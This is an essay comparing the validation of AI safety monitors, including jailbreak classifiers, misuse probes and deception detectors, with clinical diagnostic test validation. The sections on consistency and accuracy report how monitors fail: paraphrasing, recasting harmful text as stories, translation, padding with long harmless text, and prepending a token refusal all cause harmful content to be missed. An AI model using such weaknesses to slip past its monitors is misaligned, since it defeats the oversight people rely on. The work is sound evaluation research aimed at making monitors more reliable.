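# Validating AI safety monitors the way clinical diagnostic tests are validated

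## How medical tests are validated and what AI safety monitors do

An AI safety monitor is a classifier that reads a language model's inputs, its outputs, the reasoning it writes before answering, or its internal activity, and flags what looks like an attack, misuse or deception. Companies run monitors alongside the model they want to protect, called the guarded model. A flag can cut an answer off halfway, send the exchange to a second check, or count towards a ban. A diagnostic test likewise returns a result that somebody acts on, usually without being certain that it is right. Medical researchers have spent about fifty years working out what evidence a test needs before doctors rely on it, and they learned much of this from tests that looked good early on and then disappointed.

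### Monitors and their designs

Many monitors look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitors that Anthropic built to guard its Claude models. They cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trains them on synthetic conversations that follow a written "constitution" for that subject.

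Misuse monitors look for harmful requests, whether or not the user has disguised them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) addresses requests for help with cyberattacks, which are especially hard to detect. Someone breaking into a network and someone defending it send very similar prompts, and both sound a bit like ordinary programmers. Machine learning researchers use the term "hard negative" for a harmless item that closely resembles a harmful one.

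When the concern is deception, the monitor checks the guarded model itself. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a deception detector as a method that could predict when an AI system is being strategically deceptive, without necessarily needing evidence from its behaviour.

The most direct way to build a monitor is to train a language model further on labelled exchanges until it returns a score for harm. Anthropic fine-tuned its main classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The classifier scores the user's prompt, then scores the answer in batches as the guarded model produces it, using the prompt as context each time, so it can stop an answer partway through.

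A prompted language model needs no extra training to act as a monitor. The developer sends the exchange to an ordinary model with a fixed instruction, and the model returns a verdict. Kramár and colleagues tried this with three sizes of Gemini, and eight other wordings of the instruction brought no significant improvement. Both designs are expensive because a second language model has to read everything that passes through the first. If the two models are of similar size, monitoring can double the cost.

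Probes avoid most of that cost. As the guarded model works through a text, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into long lists of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies the activations $x_j$ of each of the $n$ tokens by a list of learned weights $w$, averages the results, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

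$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right)$$

The guarded model has to compute the activations anyway, so only this last step of arithmetic is extra. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 operations per token for a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with roughly 8 billion for running even a small separate language model. Averaging can miss a short harmful passage in a very long document because the passage barely changes the mean. Kramár and colleagues therefore built probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens. Cunningham and colleagues worried about the opposite error, in which a single token with an unusually high score gets a harmless answer flagged, so in training they smoothed the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens.

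Other monitors read the guarded model's written reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps may reveal a plan that the answer would not. These monitors are defined by what they read and can be either fine-tuned classifiers or prompted models. They can detect only what the guarded model writes down.

Developers also chain monitors into cascades, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two fine-tuned classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. The first classifier used about 77% of the compute because it read everything, while the second read only the roughly 10% of traffic passed on to it. They later replaced the first classifier with a probe. Kramár and colleagues gave their cascade two thresholds.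 It passes exchanges whose probe score is below the lower threshold, immediately flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted Gemini model to decide.

### Counting right and wrong flags

*STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) sets out medicine's settled vocabulary for how well a test performs. The target condition is what the test should detect, such as a disease in medicine, or a harmful exchange or deceptive act in AI monitoring. The reference standard is the best available way of deciding whether the target condition is present. It might be a biopsy for a suspected tumour, while for a monitor it is usually a person or another language model grading the exchange against written rules. Deception is harder to grade because, as Smith and colleagues argue, researchers currently lack examples they can confidently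 label as deceptive or honest.

Most monitors return a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. Developers balance the two in different ways. For several comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds at which a monitor would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of false alarms and missed attacks, with the most weight on false alarms on benign traffic.

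Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, which machine learning researchers call recall, is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 90 out of 100. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test leaves unflagged, 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the test flags, 5%. Prevalence is the share of true cases among everything tested, 1%. The flag rate is the share of all items that the test flags, 585 out of 10,000.

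A person reading the flags cares most about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged items that are true cases, or precision in machine learning. Here it is 90 out of 585, about 15%. So a monitor that sounds accurate on paper is wrong in more than five flags out of six. The general formula, with $Se$ for sensitivity, $Sp$ for specificity and $\pi$ for prevalence, is

$$PPV = \frac{Se \cdot \pi}{Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)}$$

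The predictive value is low mainly because harmful exchanges are rare. If half the exchanges were harmful, as they might be in a test set assembled by hand, the same monitor would have a predictive value of about 95%. At one harmful exchange in a thousand, it would have less than 2%. Better specificity can also raise the predictive value. With prevalence back at 1% and specificity at 99.9%, about 90% of flags are true.

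The ten missed cases are also a problem, because they sit somewhere among 9,415 exchanges that nobody has reason to look at. Reviewers who check only the flags can work out the predictive value but have no direct way to get the sensitivity. (Verification bias is the medical name for the error that arises when the test result decides which items get checked against the reference standard.)

Researchers often summarise a monitor by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a single number that needs no threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that the test scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two monitors with the same AUROC can behave very differently in use. Given 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless exchanges, one monitor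 might score 90 of the harmful exchanges above every harmless one and the other 10 below all of them. Its AUROC is 0.9, and it can catch those 90 with no false alarms. Another might score 990 of the harmless exchanges, the hard negatives, above every harmful one and the rest below. Its AUROC is also 0.9, but it can't catch any harmful exchange without also flagging those 990 harmless ones.

### The stages of medical validation

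*Proposals for a phased evaluation of medical tests* (Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt, 2009) traces the staged evaluation of tests to an argument about the CT scanner. American hospitals bought scanners widely in the early 1970s, and people began to wonder whether patients were any better off. A committee set up by the American College of Radiology in 1972 distinguished between a test's effects on the diagnosis, on the treatment plan and on how the patient fared. Other researchers published variations on this idea between 1978 and 2007, and Lijmer and colleagues counted 19 distinct schemes.

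The best known comes from Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*. It has six levels, and Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, give typical measures for each:

1. Technical efficacy: the quality of the image itself, such as its resolution and contrast.
2. Diagnostic accuracy: sensitivity, specificity, predictive values, AUROC.
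3. Diagnostic thinking: whether the result changes what the doctor believes is wrong.
4. Therapeutic efficacy: whether it changes the treatment.
5. Patient outcome: survival, pain, quality of life, further procedures avoided.
6. Societal efficacy: costs and benefits across a whole population.

Geneticists use a shorter scheme called ACCE, after analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications. It was developed in a project that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supported from 2000 to 2004, and it contains 44 questions. Analytic validity is whether a test's measurements are accurate and repeatable. The National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017) includes here agreement within and between laboratories, and robustness to changes of operator, instrument, temperature and batch of chemicals. Clinical validity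 is whether the result identifies the target condition in the people for whom doctors will order the test. Clinical utility is whether using the test leads to better outcomes than not using it. The two schemes correspond fairly well. Level 1 of the longer scheme is analytic validity, level 2 is clinical validity, and the National Academies text treats levels 3 to 5 as three kinds of clinical utility.

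Fryback and Thornbury wrote that success at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success higher up. Cystic fibrosis testing shows the first gap. The laboratory test has excellent analytic validity. It detects the relevant mutations in about 98% of samples that contain one and correctly reports none in about 99.7% of those that don't, according to Palomaki, McClain and Haddow (2005), in *ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests*. But couples want to know whether they are both carriers, and the recommended panel of mutations identified only 78% of non-Hispanic white carrier couples and 42% of African American ones. The laboratory read the DNA correctly in both groups, but the mutations on the panel were a less complete guide to the disease among African American couples. A monitor could have the same trouble if it gave every exchange a perfectly repeatable score for, say,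 how much chemistry it contained, because chemistry content is an incomplete guide to whether an exchange is harmful.

Clinical validity measured in conveniently chosen subjects may not hold for the people tested in practice. *Evaluating genomic tests from bench to bedside* (Lin, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reports that early stool DNA tests for bowel cancer had a sensitivity of around 90% when researchers compared known patients with healthy controls, but only about 25% to 50% in an ordinary screening population. Doctors call this error spectrum bias. It occurs when the cases or non-cases in a study are easier or harder to classify than those in practice. *Evaluating diagnostic strategies for early detection of cancer* (Walter, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) states that the vast majority of cancer tests that look promising in early development later perform inadequately in the low-prevalence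 populations where doctors would use them.

A valid test may still not help anyone. Factor V Leiden is a gene variant that raises the risk of blood clots, and tests for it have good clinical validity. Yet Lin and colleagues found no evidence of clinical utility for patients who had already had an unexplained clot, or for their relatives, who were unlikely to benefit much from knowing about the variant. They contrast it with BRCA testing for inherited breast cancer risk. A woman who learns she carries a BRCA mutation can have preventive surgery, and studies show better survival among women who do.

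There is less evidence at the higher levels of the scale. Waite and colleagues complain that radiology research rarely goes beyond the two lowest levels, and that radiologists often assume accuracy will benefit the patient. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes the same pattern in tests for infectious disease, where the trials that manufacturers run for regulators concentrate on levels 1 and 2 and may not satisfy insurers deciding whether to pay for a test.

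Not everyone thinks a test should be evaluated one level at a time. Lijmer and colleagues argue that Fryback and Thornbury never proposed a sequence, and that level 3 in particular is both hard to study and dispensable. When researchers at the University of Michigan tried to measure how much a kidney X-ray changed doctors' plans, the doctors resisted writing a plan before seeing the X-ray. Changes to a test during development also send its evaluation back to an earlier stage, which matters for any product whose maker keeps retraining it. The *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* (2024), which adapts the six levels to AI that reads medical scans, adds a seventh for whether the system works in the particular hospital that installs it.

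### Intended use

Before any of these stages, the reviewers in an ACCE review settle which disorder the test is for, who will take it and in what setting. The later questions can't be answered without this because, according to Cohen and colleagues, a test's accuracy varies with the setting, the patients and any earlier testing. *A Systematic Review of the Value Assessment Frameworks* (Hoxhaj, Govaerts and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme for genetic tests that reflects this by distinguishing an assay from a test. An assay is a method for finding out whether a substance is present, while a test is an assay that doctors use for a stated purpose in a stated group of people. Under this scheme, only a test can have clinical validity or utility.

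A trained classifier is an assay in this sense. It becomes a test once somebody has fixed the target condition, the guarded model, the traffic, the threshold and the action that follows a flag. The consequences of an error depend heavily on that action. The monitor in the table above raises 585 flags, of which 495 are false positives. If each flag blocks an answer, 495 people with harmless requests get a refusal. If each flag sends the exchange to a second monitor, the same errors use a little more computing and perhaps nobody notices. If the flags join a queue for human review, reviewers at a service with a million exchanges a day have 58,500 to read daily, and they read them only after the harmful answers have gone out.

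Medicine sorts these situations by a test's position relative to other tests. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006) distinguish three roles in *Comparative accuracy*. A triage test comes first, and only patients with a particular result go on to the existing test. The Ottawa ankle rules, for example, are a short checklist that spares people an X-ray when a fracture is unlikely. An add-on test comes after the existing ones, as when doctors reserve an expensive PET scan for cancer patients in whom ordinary scans found no spread. A replacement test takes the place of an existing one, as magnetic resonance imaging replaced myelography (an X-ray with dye in the spinal canal) for spinal cord injuries. *Targeted test evaluation* (2019) adds a fourth role, a new test where none existed before. The first monitor that a company puts on a product has this role.

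The first stage of a cascade is a triage test. A triage test that rules disease out needs very high sensitivity because the cases it misses get no further testing, but it can produce many false positives. Cunningham and colleagues reasoned the same way when they set their first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. The more expensive second monitor and any later human reviewer then work as add-on tests that remove false alarms. In a medical example from Bossuyt and colleagues, family doctors follow two screening questions for depression by asking whether the patient wants help, which improves specificity and leaves sensitivity the same.

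Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* that the accuracy of such a sequence depends on whether the tests make the same mistakes, as well as on the accuracy of each test. Suppose the first monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second would wrongly flag 2%. If their errors are unrelated, both wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges, or about 10 of the 9,900 in the example. If the first also wrongly flags every exchange that the second would, the figure is 2%, or 198. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a fine-tuned classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two fine-tuned classifiers did, which is one reason to combine a probe with a classifier.

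Replacing one test with another calls for a direct comparison, ideally with both tests done on the same patients. This is often awkward in medicine but easy for AI monitors, because a developer can run the old and new monitors on the same stored exchanges.

Blocking in real time has no close medical equivalent. In a clinic, a doctor considers the test result before choosing a treatment and may disbelieve it. When a monitor blocks answers in real time, a flag triggers the block automatically, so levels 3 and 4 are reduced to a line of code that sets what happens above the threshold. Both levels apply in full again if a person reviews the flags.

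The evidence for each stage comes from a different kind of study. Most of the medical study designs that Lijmer et al. and Walter et al. list have a recognisable counterpart in studies of monitors.

| Stage | Level | Study of a medical test | Study of a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic validity | 1 | Repeated measurements across laboratories, operators and instruments | Repeated runs on the same exchanges, across software versions and trivial changes of format |
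| Clinical validity, selected cases | 2 | Known patients against healthy controls | Known attacks against known harmless prompts |
| Clinical validity, intended use | 2 | Test and reference standard in the people eligible for testing | Monitor and reference standard on a sample of real traffic, including unflagged exchanges |
| Clinical utility, decisions | 3–4 | Diagnoses and treatment plans before and after the result | Reviewers' judgments and actions with and without the flag |
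| Clinical utility, outcomes | 5 | Randomised trial of testing against usual care | Comparison of harm with and without action on flags |
| Societal effects | 6 | Cost-effectiveness analysis and surveillance after adoption | Costs, wrongful refusals and harms across all users |

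## Bench tests of whether a monitor gives consistent results

Before offering a new test to patients, a laboratory measures how much the result varies when the sample is unchanged. *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* (Masucci, Cesano and colleagues, 2016) divides this work on analytic validity into a pre-analytical phase (collecting and preparing the specimen), an analytical phase (the measurement) and a post-analytical phase (turning the measurement into a result). Laboratories commonly make five checks, and each has a counterpart for monitors.

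| Laboratory check | What the laboratory varies | What a monitor's developer can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Nothing: same sample, same instrument, run twice | Nothing: same exchange, run twice |
| Reproducibility | The laboratory | The hardware or the service that runs the monitor |
| Limit of detection | The amount of the substance, down to the least that the test reliably finds | The length of harmless text around a short harmful passage |
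| Interference | Other substances in the sample | Wording, formatting, language or added text that leaves the content alone |
| Batch agreement | The batch of reagent | The monitor's prompt, numerical precision or software version |

Most of these checks don't require anyone to know whether an exchange is harmful, so they take little effort. Developers can run them even on deception monitors, for which trustworthy labels are scarce.

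### The same exchange twice

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which several monitors received 200 chatbot requests and 200 emails, then received each one twice more, unchanged. For each chatbot request, a monitor had to choose pass, review or block, or a separate support option for self-harm. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model prompted to act as a monitor, changed its decision on 7.5% of the repeats, and four other prompted models did so on 4.8% to 8.6%. JEV, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, changed its decision on 1.0%. On the emails, which the monitors checked for phishing, neither JEV nor Meta's open classifier Llama Guard 3 changed any decisions.

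JEV gave steady results partly because of its threshold. Its raw severity score changed on 75% of the repeats, but rarely by enough to cross the threshold. The same scores could give worse repeatability at a different threshold.

Setting a language model's temperature to zero makes it pick the most probable next token every time instead of sampling, but this doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested five models at temperature zero as judges of AI agent transcripts, and between 0.7% and 6.8% of paired reruns still disagreed. By contrast, *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) reports no changed decisions when Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ruled on 100 contested moderation cases 1,000 times each at a temperature of 0.1, although its reasoning was moderately or highly unstable in half of the cases.

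Much of the remaining noise comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how many requests a server processes together (the batch size). *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) measured the effect on small sentiment and topic classifiers. Scores matched exactly under identical conditions. Changing the batch size altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons with 32-bit numbers, but it moved one predicted probability by 56.7 percentage points with the 16-bit format bf16.

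Some serving software can add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested this on 55 cases chosen because their refusal scores had changed before. The standard software changed 22 labels and the fixed-order version changed none. Fixed-order addition is slower, though. Kasa and colleagues measured delays 1.3 to 1.5 times as long on large batches, while *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 4% in its own set-up. A company that runs its own monitor can decide whether to accept the slowdown, but one that rents a model from another provider may not have that choice.

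Published averages can hide verdicts that change between runs. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which regenerated and regraded model responses, 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed between runs, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. A reported rate of disagreement between runs also needs a definition, because studies count disagreement differently. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, notes that the share of cases with any disagreement cannot fall as runs are added, so it also reports the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, count any disagreement among three runs, while Weng and colleagues count pairs. When three yes-or-no verdicts split, two of the three pairs disagree, so if 6% of cases have any disagreement, 4% of pairs disagree.

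### The same content in different words

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used a language model to paraphrase chatbot responses and tested whether the paraphrases changed the labels given by six open monitors. Fewer than 1% of the responses that a monitor had confidently labelled safe changed label, compared with 36% to 75% of those it had confidently labelled unsafe. One monitor scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 98% safe and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as 41% safe, apparently because of the word "unsafe". The high figures need some caution because a small model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, and a response counted as changed if even one of its paraphrases got a different label.

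In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 model responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People then relabeled the rewritten responses, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. But the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful responses when they read like stories, up from 12% in their original form. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before but raised more false alarms. The HarmBench classifier's increase amounts to only 12 of the 50 harmful responses, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

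Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem of meaning by leaving each response unchanged and adding a fixed sentence or two around it. A clinical laboratory would call the added text an interfering substance. When a harmful response opened with a token refusal, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", though it was inconsistent on only 0.5% of unaltered responses. Llama Guard 4 changed 12.3% when the added text mentioned a university course. Arguably, a refusal or a claimed course adds new information. Disclaimers and other changes of tone changed only about 2% of these two monitors' verdicts. Another open monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never changed more than 1.2%, which is less than its verdicts varied when it was rerun on the same text.

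Translation can also affect a monitor's results. Li and colleagues found that six monitors let through 8% to 14% of the harmful requests in Chinese that they had caught in English. In a first attempt, JEV had looked far better than the other monitors, but only because the translating model had silently refused 43% of the requests. The gap disappeared once every request had a translation. The missing translations were a pre-analytical error, like a blood sample spoiled on the way to the laboratory.

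### Short harmful passages in long texts

A laboratory finds a test's limit of detection by measuring weaker and weaker samples. Eiras and colleagues did something similar by attaching harmless text of increasing length to harmful responses, and the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 94%.

Li and colleagues got a more reassuring result with newer monitors. When they surrounded harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text, no monitor lost more than 5% of its detections. They had meant to include requests close to JEV's threshold, where dilution should matter most, but later found that their "near" group was farther from the threshold than their "far" group. The experiment therefore shows that these monitors can find fairly obvious harmful requests in long texts, but not whether they can find borderline ones.

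Position can matter as well as length. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found that moving the phrase "credit card details" within a request could by itself reverse a verdict. A good dilution test would therefore vary the strength of the harmful passage, its position and the length of the text around it.

### New prompts, software and guarded models

A prompted monitor works from a written policy, and somebody will eventually edit the policy. Weng and colleagues rewrote one without changing its meaning, which three human annotators had to confirm for every rewrite. They then subtracted the rerun noise:

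$$\text{excess flip rate} = P(\text{verdict changes after rewriting}) - P(\text{verdict changes on rerun})$$

Moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to the front produced an excess of 9.1% in DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% on plain reruns. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, showed no excess. As a control, the researchers deliberately made the policy more lenient. This changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the verdicts depended on the policy's content. Some edits make a monitor more consistent. For example, when Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter prompt about judging only the content, the effect of the token refusal fell from 19.9% to 1.7%.

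Changes in software and hardware are harder to spot because the monitor is nominally the same. *Exact on Paper* reports that storing a model's working memory in 8-bit numbers changed 3.91% of graded answers, even with software that made reruns match exactly. Kasa and colleagues moved their classifiers from a graphics processor to an ordinary processor with 8-bit arithmetic. Classifiers that output a label directly changed about 0.3% of their labels, while those that compare how well each label explains the text changed 5.6% on average and 39% in the worst case. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tested a speed-up in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. The wording changed, but there was no measurable effect on safety scores.

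A change of version can also alter what a score means. A monitor is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. To measure the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort $N$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

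Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine monitors in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found them generally overconfident. The lowest average error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. The error also depended on which model had written the response. For the original Llama Guard, it was 10.5% on text from Llama 2 and 49.4% on text from Solar. So replacing the guarded model can make a monitor's threshold unsuitable even if the monitor hasn't changed. Newer monitors do somewhat better. Lek and colleagues report 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for their own design, which compares how well "safe" and "unsafe" explain the text. Kasa and colleagues found broadly the same approach the most sensitive to a change of hardware, so the better calibration may come with less reproducible results.

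The obvious remedy is to recalibrate after the change. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a paper on models that may decline to answer, recommends calibrating at the same numerical precision as the deployed model. With this calibration, the error rate stayed below the 10% limit at every precision tested.

Probes need more than recalibration when the guarded model is retrained. A probe's learned weights pick out a direction in the model's activations that was associated with harm in the training examples. Retraining the model can move the activations, so the old direction may no longer track harm. If the new model's lists of activations have a different length, they can't be multiplied by the old weights at all. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) offers indirect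 evidence of how much models can differ. It reports a separation of about 5.4 standard deviations for harmful content in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 1.3 in Dolphin 2.9, a model with modified safety training. Compressing Llama to lower precision changed such figures by at most 4.4%. A compressed copy might therefore need only a recheck, while a retrained model needs a new probe. The developer has to run labelled exchanges through the new model, train the probe on the new activations, choose a threshold and repeat the bench tests. Probes also differ from one another because of chance in training, which Kramár and colleagues examined with 100 random seeds.

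AI models get new releases every few months and human blood doesn't, so an AI device whose maker keeps updating it is a closer medical precedent than a blood test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

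A company could write the same kind of plan for a monitor. It would rerun a fixed set of stored exchanges after every update and decide in advance how many changed verdicts are too many, allowing for those that change on a rerun even without an update. The plan would also have to cover updates to the model being monitored, which another team may control, and no regulator like the FDA would check the plan. Tests of stability can be missing in medicine too. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies in which language models graded healthcare AI, none of which had tested whether the grades stayed stable over time.

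### Whether consistency matters if the monitor is wrong

A monitor that never flags anything is perfectly repeatable. Llama Guard 3 never changed its mind about a phishing email, but it caught only 52% of them. When a mention of a university course fooled Llama Guard 4, it nearly always fooled it three times out of three. Training for consistency can even make a monitor worse. Pinneri and Louizos tried pulling the scores of all paraphrases towards their average, and the monitors became more consistent partly by calling more things safe, while their accuracy fell. (A more cautious target reduced label changes and raised accuracy for most models.)

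A consistent monitor isn't necessarily accurate, but inconsistency limits how accurate a monitor can be. Suppose a monitor would get every exchange right, except that it reverses 5% of its verdicts at random. It then misses 5% of harmful exchanges and flags 5% of harmless ones, so later studies can't find a sensitivity or specificity above 95%, except through luck in sampling. Among 10,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, it raises 95 true flags and 495 false ones, a positive predictive value of 16%.

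For a monitor that also makes ordinary mistakes, with sensitivity $Se$ before the reversals and a share $r$ of verdicts reversed, the measured sensitivity is

$$Se_{\text{measured}} = (1-r)\,Se + r\,(1-Se)$$

The false positive rate follows the same formula. If a monitor starts with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, its sensitivity drops to 86% and its false positive rate rises to 9.5%. At the same prevalence, its positive predictive value falls from about 15% to 8%.

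Real reversals aren't spread at random. Kasa and colleagues found that those due to rounding cluster where the two leading labels are nearly tied. Whatever the pattern, if each exchange has one right verdict, at least one of any two runs that disagree must be wrong. The average error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate, which can be measured without knowing the right verdicts. GPT-6 Astra's 7.5% disagreement rate implies that at least 3.75% of its decisions on those requests were wrong.

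Running the monitor three times and taking the majority verdict would cut the random reversals in the example from 5% to about 0.7%, at three times the cost. Majority voting does little about errors that repeat from run to run. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o-mini, the share of verdicts that the token refusal changed fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

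## Accuracy studies on known attacks and known harmless prompts

To measure a monitor's accuracy, researchers need exchanges they already know to be attacks or harmless. The quickest way to get them is to collect attacks from one place and harmless prompts from another, then run the monitor on both. Most monitor benchmarks work like this. Medical researchers call this a case-control design. They recruit people with the disease (cases) and people without it (controls) separately, instead of testing everyone who comes to a clinic with the relevant symptoms.

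The design is attractive because harmful exchanges are rare. If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, a researcher who wants 100 attacks from ordinary traffic has to grade about a million exchanges, but a public collection of attacks takes minutes to download. The drawback is spectrum bias. According to UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, people recruited this way often have a more clear-cut disease status than patients in practice. The design also can't measure a monitor's positive predictive value in use, because the researchers choose the prevalence of attacks.

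### A blood test for bowel cancer

In the 1960s Phil Gold and colleagues discovered carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance present in bowel tumours and in the fetal gut. Their blood test for it appeared nearly perfect. It was positive in 35 of 36 patients with bowel cancer, and negative in healthy people and in patients with diseases outside the gut.

*Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* (LeBel, Deodhar and Brown, 1972) reported results from an improved version of the test in 154 people. It was positive in 46 of 56 bowel cancers (82%). But it was also positive in 14 of 18 patients with inflammation through the full thickness of the bowel wall, 6 of 8 with chronic colitis of the lining and 8 of 12 with diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). None of these patients had any microscopic sign of cancer.

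The test's specificity depended on whom the researchers used as controls. It was 86% among the 14 healthy people and 26% among the 38 people with inflamed bowels, who were the test's hard negatives. The groups are small, but the difference is large, and a doctor is much more likely to order the test for someone with bowel trouble than for someone who feels fine.

The earlier version of the test had detected 65% of bowel cancers and wrongly flagged 33% of diverticulitis cases. A new version with improved chemistry detected more cancers but doubled the false positives in diverticulitis. Another team had found only one positive result among 41 colitis patients, and surgeons then discovered that this patient did have cancer. LeBel and colleagues suspected that the other team's patients had milder disease than their own, since most came from an outpatient clinic and their own were ill enough to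 need surgery. Describing a control group as "people with colitis" was too loose because it left out how severe the disease was.

In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein used CEA as one of two examples of tests that had caused early optimism and then disappointment. Their diagnosis was that a study needs a broad range of both diseased and non-diseased people, or the test may look falsely good at ruling the disease in and ruling it out. (They didn't use the name "spectrum bias". That came later.)

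The range of cases matters as much as the range of controls. *Evaluation of serum CEA, CYFRA21-1 and CA125 for the early detection* covers stored blood from people not yet diagnosed with cancer. At the usual threshold, CEA identified 25% of those within a year of diagnosis and 3% of those three to four years away. Halving the threshold raised the one-year figure to 57.5% but lowered specificity from 95% to 81%. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* pools published studies of CEA in bowel cancer and gives a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 86%. The thresholds vary, so these results aren't strictly comparable, but all the sensitivities are far below 35 out of 36.

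### How large the error is

Medical researchers have tried to measure how much case-control designs flatter a test. They usually express a test's performance as a diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity:

$$DOR = \frac{Se}{1-Se}\cdot\frac{Sp}{1-Sp}$$

A useless test has a diagnostic odds ratio of 1, and higher is better. An analysis published in 1999 compared 218 evaluations of medical tests. Those with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those done in a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 would make both appear to be about 87%, and the test's error rate would appear about a third lower than it is.

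A second analysis, from 2006, covered 487 studies, only five of which compared severe cases with healthy controls. The ratios in those five were 4.9 times as high, enough to make the same test look about 90% sensitive and specific. However, the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the estimate is compatible with no inflation. The effect was large for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about drinking. A later analysis of 705 studies found no statistically significant average effect of the design, but the effect varied widely between kinds of test.

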